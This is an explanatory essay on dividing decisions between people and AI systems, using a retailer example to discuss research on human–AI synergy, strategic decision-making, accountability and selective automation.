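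*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that the earlier experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. It re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants received the correct answers.

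The combination did slightly better than the better of the two with such feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly worse without it (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure differed clearly from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the combination did clearly worse without feedback (*g* = −0.31) and may have done better with it (*g* = 0.30, from only 24 effect sizes). None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between them could explain the contrast.

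If Berger and colleagues are right, people choose overrides poorly partly because the experiments are short and the participants are unfamiliar with the task. The retailer's buyers soon see how a changed order turned out, and they could keep a record of their overrides, but the directors who choose a country don't get this kind of practice.

### From accurate predictions to good decisions

Even a system that is more accurate on average will be wrong in some cases where a person is right. Grove and Meehl criticized clinicians who used this as a reason to ignore statistics. They imagined a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers, one with five bullets in its six chambers and the other with one. The prisoner should obviously choose the second revolver, even though he will pull the trigger only once.

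The example assumes that the prisoner knows only the odds. If he had seen the single bullet lined up with the barrel, he should take the other revolver. A buyer who knows that a kettle supplier's factory has just burned down is in a similar position if the forecasting system does not have this information. The buyer's knowledge justifies changing that order, but it does not justify routinely changing orders on a hunch.

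Comparing accuracy also requires choosing which cases to average over, which can be difficult. Grove and Meehl accept that a patient belongs to many groups at once, each with its own rate of recovery, and that it is often unclear which rate applies. Similarly, the retailer's system may forecast better than its buyers on average across 20,000 products but worse for products that have just gone on sale. "Wherever it is more accurate" could therefore refer to the whole range, one department or a single kind of product, and this choice affects whether the system or the buyers decide.

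A forecast also does not determine a decision by itself. Suppose a coat earns £60 if it sells during the season and loses £20 if it does not. To maximise expected profit, the retailer should order enough coats to have a

60/(60 + 20) = 75%

chance of meeting all the demand. If the two amounts were reversed, it should order only enough for a 25% chance. The forecast is the same in both cases, but the orders differ because the costs of the two mistakes differ. Medicine has the same problem. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that the choice between a rule and a doctor's judgement depends on the benefits of correct diagnoses and the harms of false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a person may be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very costly errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

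Kahneman thought that a program could make such evaluations too. It could observe someone's choices, infer what they value and choose for them more consistently than they would themselves. This seems plausible for coat orders, because the retailer has thousands of past orders to learn from. The retailer can also state its costs once, as a policy, and let the system apply them to every order. Neither method would help much with a decision about a new country, because the board has made few such decisions and its directors may want different things.

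The available records can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Burgess's data covered only prisoners whom the parole board had released, and an insurer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have fared. A formula may predict well for the people in such records and badly for everyone else. If the organisation then lets the formula decide whom to accept, it will also be using the formula on the kinds of people it used to reject, for whom nobody has tested it.

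### Making strategy verifiable

Felipe Csaszar, a strategy researcher at the University of Michigan, extends the argument to the decisions that Edwards, Duan and Robins left to people. In his essay for *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), he defines strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value, so it depends on foresight and therefore on prediction. He thinks AI can do strategy if researchers first make strategy more verifiable, meaning that people can tell clearly and soon from the outcomes whether a decision was good.

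Csaszar proposes a system in which LLMs are components, rather than a single LLM that a chief executive asks for the company's next move. Programs for chess and Go combine a rough estimate of how good a position is with a search through an enormous number of moves, and he expects a similar method to work for business. The retailer would have the system generate and score thousands of combinations of country, type of shop and opening date, instead of asking it whether to enter Portugal. The system would then test the most promising combinations in simulations or small experiments. Several AI agents could also debate each plan, with one proposing it, another attacking it, and others playing the competitors and customers.

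Csaszar's comparison with chess does not show a weakness of large searches. A chess program can calculate exactly what position each move leads to, whereas a simulated competitor is a guess. If the scores contain errors, the top-scoring option is likely to be one that the system has overrated. Suppose a system scores a million equally good plans, and its profit estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of £1 million. The best-looking plan will appear almost £5 million better than it is. Searching more plans increases this overestimate, so the experiments that follow the search matter at least as much as the search.

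A system also needs to learn from its results. A chess program improves because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but strategy has no equally clear signal. Csaszar wants researchers to build one from three kinds of measure. The first is a set of standard forecasting tasks, such as predicting how a product launch will turn out or how share prices will react to a company's announcement. In the second, experts rate plans made by AI against plans made by people. The third tests systems for the abilities one would want in a chief executive, such as reasoning about causes.

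Forecasting tasks would avoid the problem that one board makes few strategic decisions, because they pool the decisions of many companies. But their measures differ in how directly they capture success. Sales show whether a launch succeeded, while a share price on the day of an announcement shows only what investors expect, and ratings are even less direct. Csaszar cites a study in which experienced investors rated business plans from an LLM more highly, on average, than plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. This shows that an LLM can write a plan that investors like, but not whether the business would have made money.

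A more accurate system might also bring a company no advantage if its competitors can buy the same one. Csaszar answers that the internet was open to everyone in 1995, yet Amazon and Google saw better than others what they could do with it. If so, part of the advantage still comes from the people who decide how to use the system.

For the foreseeable future, Csaszar himself would use AI where outcomes can be verified and feedback is quick, and keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. This would leave the retailer's board in charge of choosing a country, much as Edwards, Duan and Robins recommended. Unlike them, Csaszar expects AI to take over more decisions as measurement improves. Teppo Felin rejects this in the same collection because he thinks strategy requires a kind of reasoning about the future that AI lacks.

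## The view that people must keep strategic decisions

In March 2026, the journal *Strategy Science* published essays that Chatterji and colleagues wrote after a conference debate in August 2025. Four of the seven essayists want people to keep strategic decisions, each for a different reason. Teppo Felin objects to the way AI learns. Mari Sako argues that someone has to define the problem first. Jessica Hullman argues that companies work out their goals while they make strategy, and James Evans argues that AI systems usually give a single answer where a company needs several.

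### New theories and old data

In Felin's account, a strategist starts with a theory of cause and effect that most people do not share, and acts on it before there are data to support it. The retailer's directors might believe that Portuguese shoppers dislike driving to large stores, and that small shops beside railway stations would therefore do well. No sales figures can confirm this until such shops exist. An AI system learns from past cases and what is typical of them, and Felin thinks this prevents it from producing such a theory or recognising a good one.

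Felin and Matthias Holweg illustrate the point with a thought experiment about an LLM trained on every scientific text that existed in 1633, when Galileo was defending his theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. Felin argues that, if asked about the theory, the LLM would answer that Galileo was wrong, because that was the orthodox view in its texts. It could restate the astronomy of the day fluently but could not judge an idea that contradicted it.

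Researchers at the University of Zurich have since built something similar. Their "history LLMs" learn only from books and newspapers published before a cutoff date, which ranges from 1913 to 1946. Felin thinks such models can show whether learning patterns from text produces any ability to reason about the future, and he says it does not. But he reports no test of their forecasts against what happened next, though these models make such a test possible.

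Galileo is also a convenient example. Most scholars of 1633 would have given the same answer as the imagined LLM, and few people now remember the dissenters of that time who were wrong. Galileo also had a telescope, so he could observe the moons of Jupiter, which the LLM could only read about. A system that can arrange experiments, such as opening two trial shops in Porto, depends less on old texts than the imagined LLM.

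Csaszar replies that people also learn only from past experience. He expects large-scale search and debate among AI agents to produce new ideas, and says that systems need not think as people do, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School adds that most strategy recombines known elements. Even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of aviation research and failure. AI can search for combinations much faster than people can.

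Felin's answer is that recombination does not explain how anyone finds the few useful combinations among all the useless ones. If a business could include any five of 1,000 elements, there would be more than 8 trillion ways to choose them. A strategist uses a theory to pick out a handful worth trying. An LLM, he says, relies on how elements have appeared together before, which gives it no basis for favouring a combination that would create value.

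### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 change

Felin's argument no longer holds in the general form he gave it, which covered science as well as strategy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This statement about the limits of efficient calculation had been open since the late 1970s. The same month, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the claim that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The systems could not have copied these results from their training data. Nor could they have found them by trying combinations at random, because there are far more possible proofs than ways to choose five elements from 1,000.

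A program can check a mathematical proof but not a business plan. If an attempt at a proof fails, the system has used only computing time and can try again. To test a business plan, the directors would have to open the shops and wait for years, and they would learn the result of only one attempt.

This makes it hard to pick out the good ideas, even if a system produces plenty of them. Suppose it generates 1,000 plans for entering Portugal, of which 10 are good. A market study that passes 80% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones would pass 8 good plans and 198 bad ones, so fewer than 4% of those passed would be good.

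Felin's argument therefore still gives reason to doubt that a system can choose well between plans when results come slowly. But the directors have the same difficulty, because their theory about railway stations is a guess until customers arrive, and they cannot test it any faster than a system could. Slow feedback is a reason not to trust a system's plan, but it does not show that the directors' plan is better.

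### Averages and disagreement

Felin's objection to averages applies whether or not AI can produce new ideas. He takes it from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1961 that statistics can measure only traits that occur widely and vary between individuals. They can't measure a quality unique to one person or company, because there is nothing to compare it with. A model may show that most retailers lose money abroad, but that is little help in predicting the results of a retailer that differs from the others in the respect that matters. Grove and Meehl acknowledged a milder version of this problem, which is that a patient belongs to many groups with different rates of recovery.

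Felin also disputes Kahneman's treatment of disagreement as noise. He cites a 2025 study by Gius, which found that disagreement among the judges of startup competitions was the best predictor of a startup's success. Suppose one company gets 5 out of 10 from every judge, while another gets 1 from half the judges and 9 from the rest. Both average 5, but Gius's finding suggests that the second is more likely to succeed. There is an economic reason to expect this. If every retailer can see that a street in Lisbon is a good location, its rents will already be high, so a bargain has to be something most people overlook.

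This is a good objection to ranking plans by their average score, but a weaker one to using a decision-support system, because a program can measure the judges' disagreement as easily as it can average their scores.

### Investors who adopted data tools

Felin's main evidence from practice concerns venture capitalists, who invest in young companies in the hope of a rare, very large success. *Data-driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2023) studied what happened when they adopted tools such as machine learning. Bonelli explains in HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* that dozens of firms had built platforms that automatically track startups and score their prospects. The platforms look for patterns in the histories of earlier startups and extrapolate them to new ones.

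Bonelli measured how familiar a startup's business was by comparing its written description with those of earlier startups in the same industry that had received venture capital. He called this measure "backward-similarity". Firms that adopted the tools put a larger share of their investments into startups with familiar businesses. Among these startups, they became better at choosing ones that survived and raised more money. But they also became less likely to fund companies that later went public or obtained highly cited patents.

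Firms that buy such tools may already prefer safe investments, so Bonelli studied an outside event that pushed some firms towards automation: the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service. It made software and web businesses cheaper to start, which gave investors in those industries many more startups to examine and a reason to automate the work. The results suggest that the tools caused the change in what firms funded. This assumes that cloud computing affected investors' choices mainly by increasing the number of startups. If it also encouraged founders to imitate existing businesses, part of the change could be due to the kinds of startups available rather than the tools.

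A good forecast of survival can lead an investor away from breakthroughs. Suppose £1 million invested in a familiar business has a 40% chance of returning £3 million, while the same sum in an unusual one has a 5% chance of returning £30 million, and both otherwise return nothing. The familiar business returns £1.2 million on average and the unusual one £1.5 million. A system that ranks startups by their chance of success will put the familiar business first, even though its average return is lower.

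The firm could tell the system to rank startups by expected return instead. But a record of 200 unusual companies would contain only about ten successes to learn from, and those ten might have little in common. Funding fewer breakthroughs also does not necessarily mean that Bonelli's investors earned less, since they avoided more failures too. The loss may have fallen on founders with unusual ideas and on the public.

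Felin uses the study to argue that AI cannot do strategy, but in these firms experienced investors saw the scores and still chose the investments themselves. They did not make up for what the scores missed, so the findings are more direct evidence against using AI as an adviser than against using it as a replacement.

The system may still have replaced human decision-makers in some rejections. Saïd Business School's *Algorithms are deciding which startups get seen by venture capitalists* reports that firms increasingly use AI to filter startups before any human review. If nobody at the firm looks at a startup that the filter removes, the system has made that decision alone. Bonelli compared firms with and without the tools, which does not separate the effect of poor advice from that of automatic rejection. His study also includes no firm that let a system choose its investments from start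 to finish. His results count against this kind of tool as either an adviser or a replacement, and they do not support the idea that a human final decision is enough to protect unusual projects.

Data tools can also widen an investor's search. ECGI's *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists* describes tools that track thousands of startups through signs such as hiring and website traffic, so that investors depend less on introductions from people they know. It reports that firms with these tools made about 20% more investments outside their own networks, and that the companies in this group that survived the early funding rounds became major successes more often. Both studies can be right, because a founder whom no investor knows may still have a conventional business. The finding about major successes also leaves out the companies that failed early.

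Lakhani would object to judging the tools by what a perfect investor would have found. He accepts that AI lacks true causal reasoning, but says that executives rarely use it either and mostly rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information. He therefore thinks AI should be compared with real executives. He cites a study of dental diagnosis in which experienced dentists missed about 49% of the disease present and had a false-positive rate of about 31%.

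Venture capitalists make avoidable mistakes too. Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments* reports on a paper by Diag Davenport of the University of Chicago, who studied startups that had attended leading training programmes between 2009 and 2016. Investors, including sophisticated firms, often backed poor companies that an algorithm could have identified in advance. This supports Lakhani on avoiding failures, but it does not show that an algorithm would have found the breakthroughs, where Bonelli's investors fell behind.

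Lakhani's comparison also needs a way to score both sides, such as finding out whether a tooth was diseased. But if the retailer went to Portugal, nobody could find out how it would have done in Poland, so comparing its directors with a system would need many companies or a simulated market.

### Framing the problem

Sako, of the University of Oxford, compares strategists with doctors and lawyers, who diagnose a problem, reason about it and then treat it. In a merger, for example, advisers collect the other company's financial records, apply their knowledge of finance, and recommend a way to structure the deal. She thinks machine learning can largely automate diagnosis, and expert systems can largely automate reasoning. Treatment is the hardest to automate because it requires a decision suited to particular circumstances, and because neither rules nor algorithms have fully captured the know-how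 of experienced people.

Someone first has to decide what the problem is. Sako notes that exams supply the problem, so an LLM that passes medical or legal exams has not shown that it can find one. If the retailer's profits are falling, its directors might ask which country to enter, or why customers at home have started to shop elsewhere. A system that ranked 40 countries perfectly would not help if the real problem were the company's website.

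The mathematical proofs do not count against this argument. People had stated both problems decades before AI systems solved them.

Her other argument borrows the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between tasks that are easy and hard for AI to learn. An easy task has a simple link between an action and an outcome that people can observe and measure reliably. In a hard task, what works depends on the context, there may be a vast number of relevant contexts, or the problem may need a new kind of solution. Ordering kettles is easy in this sense because anyone can check whether the shelf is empty. A foreign expansion can fail because of the rent, the manager, the exchange rate or a competitor's sale, and the directors may never agree on the cause.

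Csaszar thinks AI could improve how a company represents its problem, by using models too complex for a person to hold in mind. Sako answers that somebody must still choose the problem to be modeled. She grants that AI could help people search for problems as well as solutions, but says people would have to choose which problems to pursue, and different companies would rightly choose differently. She regards this choice as a source of competitive advantage, because rivals can buy the same AI.

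That concession narrows Sako's argument considerably. If a system can suggest that the website is the problem, people are needed only to decide whether to pursue that possibility. Sako also accepts that technology may make hard tasks easy. Her case against replacement is therefore strongest where the choice between two problems depends on what the company wants as well as on which diagnosis is correct.

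### Goals that change along the way

Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks companies often discover what they want while they are making strategy. They ask a question, collect information, and revise both the question and their aims as they learn more. Suppose the directors begin by looking for the country with the highest profit after five years. The best candidate requires a large loan, and they realise while discussing it that they care more about staying independent of the banks. A system that treated the first goal as final would still recommend the loan.

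Hullman therefore wants people to guide and validate the work at every key step, and to understand the system's assumptions. A check at the end is too late if a market study has already left out the countries that the directors would have preferred under their revised goal. She would use LLMs as tools for parts of the process, such as generating ideas, finding gaps in a vaguely stated problem, simulating scenarios and analysing data.

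Her other reasons concern reliability. She cites studies in which LLMs were distracted by irrelevant details, failed to notice missing information, or defined a concept correctly but could not apply it to examples. Their ideas also tended to be less novel than people's. Training on specialised data can help, but it needs examples with known right answers. A company may have enough past results to supply them for marketing campaigns, but Hullman says it is unclear what a right answer would look like for a large decision that depends on innovation.

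Most of these findings concern models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may do better. The argument from changing goals does not depend on these findings, because even a system that made no errors would need to be told when the directors changed their goals.

Csaszar would also keep human oversight of large strategic decisions for now, but he expects to relax it as measurement improves. Hullman thinks this oversight must continue as long as strategy serves human purposes.

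Her requirement is hard to meet because an AI agent can take hundreds of small steps in a market study, and directors who have to approve them all will stop reading, much like the buyer with 1,000 orders a day. Csaszar warns that fluent answers can leave people "sleepwalking through critical decisions", and Lakhani similarly worries about people falling asleep at the wheel. The directors would do better to concentrate on the few steps that depend on their goals, such as whether to measure success after five years or fifteen. A system can help by pointing out the choices of this kind that it has made, but someone has to check that it hasn't missed any.

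### One answer or several

Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, thinks good decisions come from sustained disagreement. Studies of senior management found that successful teams argue about substance while avoiding personal friction. He sees a parallel in some recent LLMs, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Evans and his co-workers found that this reasoning often resembles a conversation between conflicting points of view, although nobody programmed the models to do this. Harder problems produced more conflict.

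This finding fits poorly with Felin's picture of a model that repeats the dominant opinion. Evans worries about the next step, in which commercial systems select one of the competing answers, polish it and present it as a recommendation. If the case for Poland was almost as good as the case for Portugal, the directors may never hear of it. People tend to accept a single credible answer without much thought, so Evans says that such a system effectively replaces its user, even though its formal role is to advise. He wants AI to show several conflicting positions and cites experiments with openly biased AI advisers in support.

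He also fears that AI will narrow what people look for. In his research on scientists, those who adopted AI tools received 160% more citations and reached senior positions 1.3 years earlier, but they moved towards established topics with plenty of data, and as a group they studied a smaller range of questions. In the same way, if competing retailers all consulted similar systems, each might receive sensible advice, yet they might all open shops in the same Portuguese towns.

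Csaszar partly answers Evans's objection, since the AI agents in his proposed system would argue over each plan. AI can evidently produce disagreement, so the objection applies to how companies present its results. A debate among agents does not help if the directors see only the winning plan. Agents that run on the same model may also share its mistakes, in which case their agreement is worth less than that of five directors with different careers.

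The value of disagreement does not by itself show that people must decide. A system could compare both sides internally and then choose a country. Evans also needs the claim, which he makes briefly, that people are still better at picking up subtle cues that require being in a particular place. A director who has walked around the shopping streets of Porto may know something that no document contains. That is a reason to include the director in the discussion, although the director could also report this knowledge to the system.

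### Accountability

Much of the debate is about what AI cannot do, and better systems or better evidence can overturn such claims. Sako insists that strategy researchers keep asking a separate question, whether people should let a system decide, even if full automation becomes possible. She does not expect many people to find AI strategists morally repugnant, as they might find AI in occupations where human contact matters, but she thinks it is still worth asking what kind of future people want.

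The main argument of this second kind is about accountability. Aaron Chatterji, who was OpenAI's chief economist when the essays appeared but wrote as a professor at Duke University, imagines a strategist who uses AI to prepare a market report. The strategist checks the report, fits it to the company, persuades the chief executive to act on it, and answers for the result. AI could do many of these tasks, but Chatterji thinks that a person will still have to be responsible for whether the strategy succeeds, and that people will want a kind of accountability that only another person can provide.

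If the retailer's Portuguese shops close, employees lose their jobs and shareholders lose money. They can demand an explanation from the directors, vote them out or, in some cases, sue them. This prospect also gives directors a reason to decide carefully, which a program lacks because it has no career or savings to lose.

A person can be accountable for decisions without making each one. The manager who installs ordering software can answer for its performance without looking at any order, because the results of thousands of orders show whether installing it was a good decision. But directors choose a country too rarely to judge from past choices whether trusting the system is a good policy. To give a real explanation of why they chose Portugal, they have to consider Portugal themselves. Accountability is therefore a much stronger reason for people to make rare, large decisions than to make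 routine reordering decisions.

In their introduction to the same journal issue, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) list four conditions under which they expect organisations to delegate strategic decisions to AI. Accountability is one of them. Applied to the retailer, they give very different results for its three decisions:

| Condition | Kettle orders | Markdown budget | New country |
|---|---|---|---|
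| Can the company score such decisions repeatedly? | Yes, within days or weeks | Twice a year, with the weather as a complication | Hardly |
| Can it limit or reverse a mistake? | Yes, by capping the size of orders | Partly, by revising the budget during the season | Only at great cost once it has signed leases |
| Can it state what a good result is? | Yes | Mostly | Not if the directors disagree |
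| Can it hold someone responsible? | The stock manager, for the policy | The merchandising manager | The board, if it has considered the choice |

Nothing in the table requires the system to reason as a person does. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues think an organisation may reasonably delegate to a system with a proven record even if nobody can explain how it works. They add that people who demand an explanation often need it to assign responsibility, not to improve the result. A board might therefore have to reject a system that chose countries well but gave no reasons the directors could defend to shareholders.

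A board might come under pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues point out that in financial trading, competition quickly moved decisions to machines once a clear measure showed that the machines did better. If such a measure is ever found for strategy, directors will have to justify overruling the system but can use its advice as an excuse when they follow it. They could still be legally responsible for the choice of country, but the law could not easily make them think about it.

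## The view that each case should go to whoever decides it better

The views described so far assign a whole kind of decision, such as reordering stock or choosing a country, either to people or to a system. Some economists and computer scientists would instead assign each case separately, because cases of the same kind can differ a great deal. The retailer's forecasting program may predict with near certainty that a popular kettle will sell out this week, yet have little data on a toaster that went on sale on Monday. They would let the system decide about the kettle and a buyer decide about the toaster.

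The idea began in computer science. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) traces it from "selective prediction", in which a model makes no prediction when its confidence is low, to "algorithmic triage", in which a person decides those cases. Most of this work treats the person's accuracy as fixed. Economists have since modelled how people respond to the system, because a buyer who sees a forecast may ignore it, copy it or stop checking.

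### The chance that an advised person is right

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for decisions with two possible answers. Suppose the retailer asks whether each product will sell out before the next delivery, and the system gives a probability *x* that it will. The method requires *x* to be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the products with *x* = 0.8 sell out. A company with records of past forecasts and results can correct probabilities that are too high or too low.

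A system that decides alone answers yes if *x* is above one half and no if it is below. Its chance of being right is therefore

max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

It is right 90% of the time at *x* = 0.9 and *x* = 0.1, but only 50% of the time at *x* = 0.5.

Agarwal and colleagues write *V*(*x*) for the chance that a person who sees *x* answers correctly. This function reflects the person's own knowledge, their effort and any mistakes they make in using the advice, so a company can measure the combined effect without separating the causes. The rule for selective automation follows directly. The person decides where *V*(*x*) is at least as high as max(*x*, 1 − *x*), and the system decides everywhere else. The accuracy at each *x* is then

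*W*(*x*) = max{*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}.

A perfectly rational person advised by the system would never do worse than it, because they could always copy its answer. In this model, accuracy is a reason to automate a case instead of leaving it to an advised person only if people use advice badly. If training taught people to use advice well, automation would still save time but would no longer reduce errors.

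The company also has to choose how much to tell the buyer. Suppose half the uncertain products have *x* = 0.4 and half have *x* = 0.6. Average accuracy is halfway between *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6) if the buyer sees the exact figures, and *V*(0.5) if the buyer learns only that the chances are about even. Exact figures are at least as good whenever *V* is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. *V* may not be convex if people stop checking when they see a confident forecast, and a vaguer message might then work better.

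All this assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which is usually false if the person and the system rely on the same evidence. Suppose a buyer always has the same information as the system. When the system gives a product a 50% chance of selling out because the evidence is balanced, the buyer can only guess and is right half the time. But if the company reports 50% as an average over products that are certain to sell out and products that are certain not to, the buyer can tell which is which and is always right.

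### An example with 100 orders

Suppose the system is confident about 70 of 100 orders and uncertain about 30. It is right in 95% of the confident cases and 60% of the uncertain ones. A buyer who sees its advice is right in 90% of the confident cases, because the buyer sometimes rejects a good forecast, and in 75% of the uncertain ones. The expected numbers of correct decisions are:

| Who decides | 70 confident cases | 30 uncertain cases | Total |
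|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides all | 66.5 | 18 | 84.5 |
| The advised buyer decides all | 63 | 22.5 | 85.5 |
| The system decides the confident cases and the buyer the rest | 66.5 | 22.5 | 89 |

A company that compared only the overall averages would keep the buyer in charge of every order and gain one correct decision in 100. Splitting the orders gains 4.5, and the buyer has to look at only 30 orders in every 100.

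The result changes with a weaker buyer, who is right in 80% of the confident cases and 55% of the uncertain ones, even with advice. This buyer would get 72.5 orders right if they decided all of them. Splitting the orders gives 83, which is worse than the 84.5 that the system achieves alone. Handing uncertain cases to a person therefore improves the result only if the person does better than the system on those cases, which here means being right more than 60% of the time.

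These totals treat all mistakes as equally bad. If some are worse than others, the retailer can apply the same method to profit instead of accuracy, provided it can measure how much profit buyers make at each value of *x*.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method online by asking American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, assessed the statements without internet access. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true.

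Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the system. They did better than the system at *x* = 0.5, where they were right 62% of the time and the system 50%, but worse when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the system rated 100% likely to be true than on those it rated 50% likely.

*V* was roughly convex, so the policy chosen by the method was to automate the cases where the system was confident and show people the exact probability for the others. In the second stage, new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The table also includes the calculated accuracy of the system alone.

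| Policy | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| The system decides everything | 73.3% |
| The system decides the confident cases; people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
| The system decides the confident cases; people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

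Splitting the cases beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points and advice on every case by 2.6 points. It also reduced the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. When people decided everything, advice improved their accuracy by about 3.5 points. Once the system had taken over the cases it was confident about, advice on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. *V* is nearly flat in the uncertain range because it hardly helps a fact-checker to know that the system puts a statement at 45% rather than 60%.

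The system and the people were therefore each useful mainly for the decisions they made alone. This result is more specific than the average in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which could not show whether dividing the cases better would have helped.

The first stage predicted the accuracy of all five policies to within 1.6 points. A company could not have predicted accuracy as well from how people do without advice. The researchers sorted the statements into three bands by probability. Unaided people's results implied accuracies of 61% in the lowest band and 74% in the highest, but people who saw the rough probabilities were right 73% and 78% of the time.

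Participants failed to benefit from confident advice mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Twenty-nine percent of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1. Professional radiologists had shown the opposite pattern in earlier research, so other users may need a different remedy.

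The August 2026 revision of the paper repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search. The model classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. The best policy would give people 13.9% of the cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would beat full automation by only 0.4 points, down from 2.3. If people decided every case with the model's advice, accuracy would be 83%, lower than that of the model alone.

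These are predictions based on how people behaved in 2024, and they assume that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one. The researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database, so its real accuracy is probably higher. Few organisations would pay staff to gain 0.4 points, so for a task like this one, sending each case to whoever decides it better now leads to almost the same arrangement as letting the more accurate system decide everything.

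### Choosing when to give advice

Some organisations want a person to make every decision. They can still choose the cases in which that person sees advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, propose showing it only where it is likely to prevent errors. For each kind of case, they estimate

the risk of error without advice − the risk of error with advice.

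Advice helps if people decide a case better with it than without it. If the organisation can provide advice in only some cases, it should choose those where advice improves decisions most. Nobody can decide the same case for the first time both with and without advice, so estimating the improvement requires different people to judge the same or similar cases under each condition.

The researchers tested this method on existing records of people classifying emails as legitimate or fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always received it. Showing advice for at most 30% of the emails, chosen by this method, raised accuracy to about 81%. A simpler policy gave advice on the emails for which a model's predictions were most uncertain, and it never did better than giving no advice. Uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much advice will help.

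They then ran two studies with 545 new participants. When identifying blurred or noisy images, people were right 80% of the time if the method chose when to show advice and 77% if they chose for themselves. The email task showed no clear difference. People in that task followed 96% of the advice they had requested but only 85% of the advice they hadn't, which may explain why the method's choices did not help more.

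*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found more support for sorting cases by confidence. In a visual reasoning task, the most accurate policy was to accept the AI's answer when its top option was far enough ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise to keep the person's answer. The researchers calculated this result from answers participants had already given, so nobody worked under the policy. They warn that a model can be confidently wrong, as when a forecasting program has no data on a fire that has destroyed a supplier's factory.

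### Letting the user choose what to hand over

In the arrangements described so far, a rule sorts the cases before anyone sees them. An organisation can also let the user sort them. A buyer, for example, might decide some orders personally and send the others to an AI agent that acts without further review. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) asked what kind of system works best in this role and found that it need not be the one that performs best alone.

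Their explanation is that the user and the system have different information about each case. A buyer may know which shop an order is for but not the latest market prices, while the system has the prices but no information about the shop. The buyer therefore has only the shop to go on when deciding whether to delegate the order.

Greenwood and colleagues illustrate the problem with 16 equally likely cases, arranged in four rows and four columns. The person sees only the row and the system only the column. The right action in each case is a number:

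| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The person always gets row 3 right because the answer there is 40 in every column. In the other rows, the person's best guess is the row's average, 12, which gives a mean squared error of 272. The best standalone system outputs each column's average: 14, 12, 40 and 10. If the person keeps row 3 and delegates the other rows to this system, the team's mean squared error is 54.5.

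But the system will never deal with row 3, so its designer can leave that row out of the averages. The system then chooses about 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0, and the team's error falls to about 5.3. If the redesigned system had to decide all 16 cases alone, its error would be about 268, compared with 202 for the standalone design. A company that chose between the two designs by testing their standalone accuracy would pick the wrong one for this team.

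Designers could improve a delegate by watching which cases users hand over and retraining it on them. In simulations, this often worked well but did not always produce the best design. The model also assumes that users know whether they or the system will do better in each category they can recognise, which is a demanding assumption for rare cases.

### Advice that repeats what the user already knows

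Even good advice can do harm if it rests on evidence the user already has. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this effect. They begin with the value of information, which is the largest reduction in expected loss that a source would allow if someone used it perfectly. If *L*₀ is the expected loss of the best decision without the source *S*, and *L*(*S*) is the expected loss of the best decision with it, then

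*v*(*S*) = *L*₀ − *L*(*S*).

For a person who already has information *H*, the value of adding the system's information *A* is *v*(*H*, *A*) − *v*(*H*). This can be close to zero even for a very accurate system if the person already has the same information. The added value can also be larger than the value of the system alone. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is available and it flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%, probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

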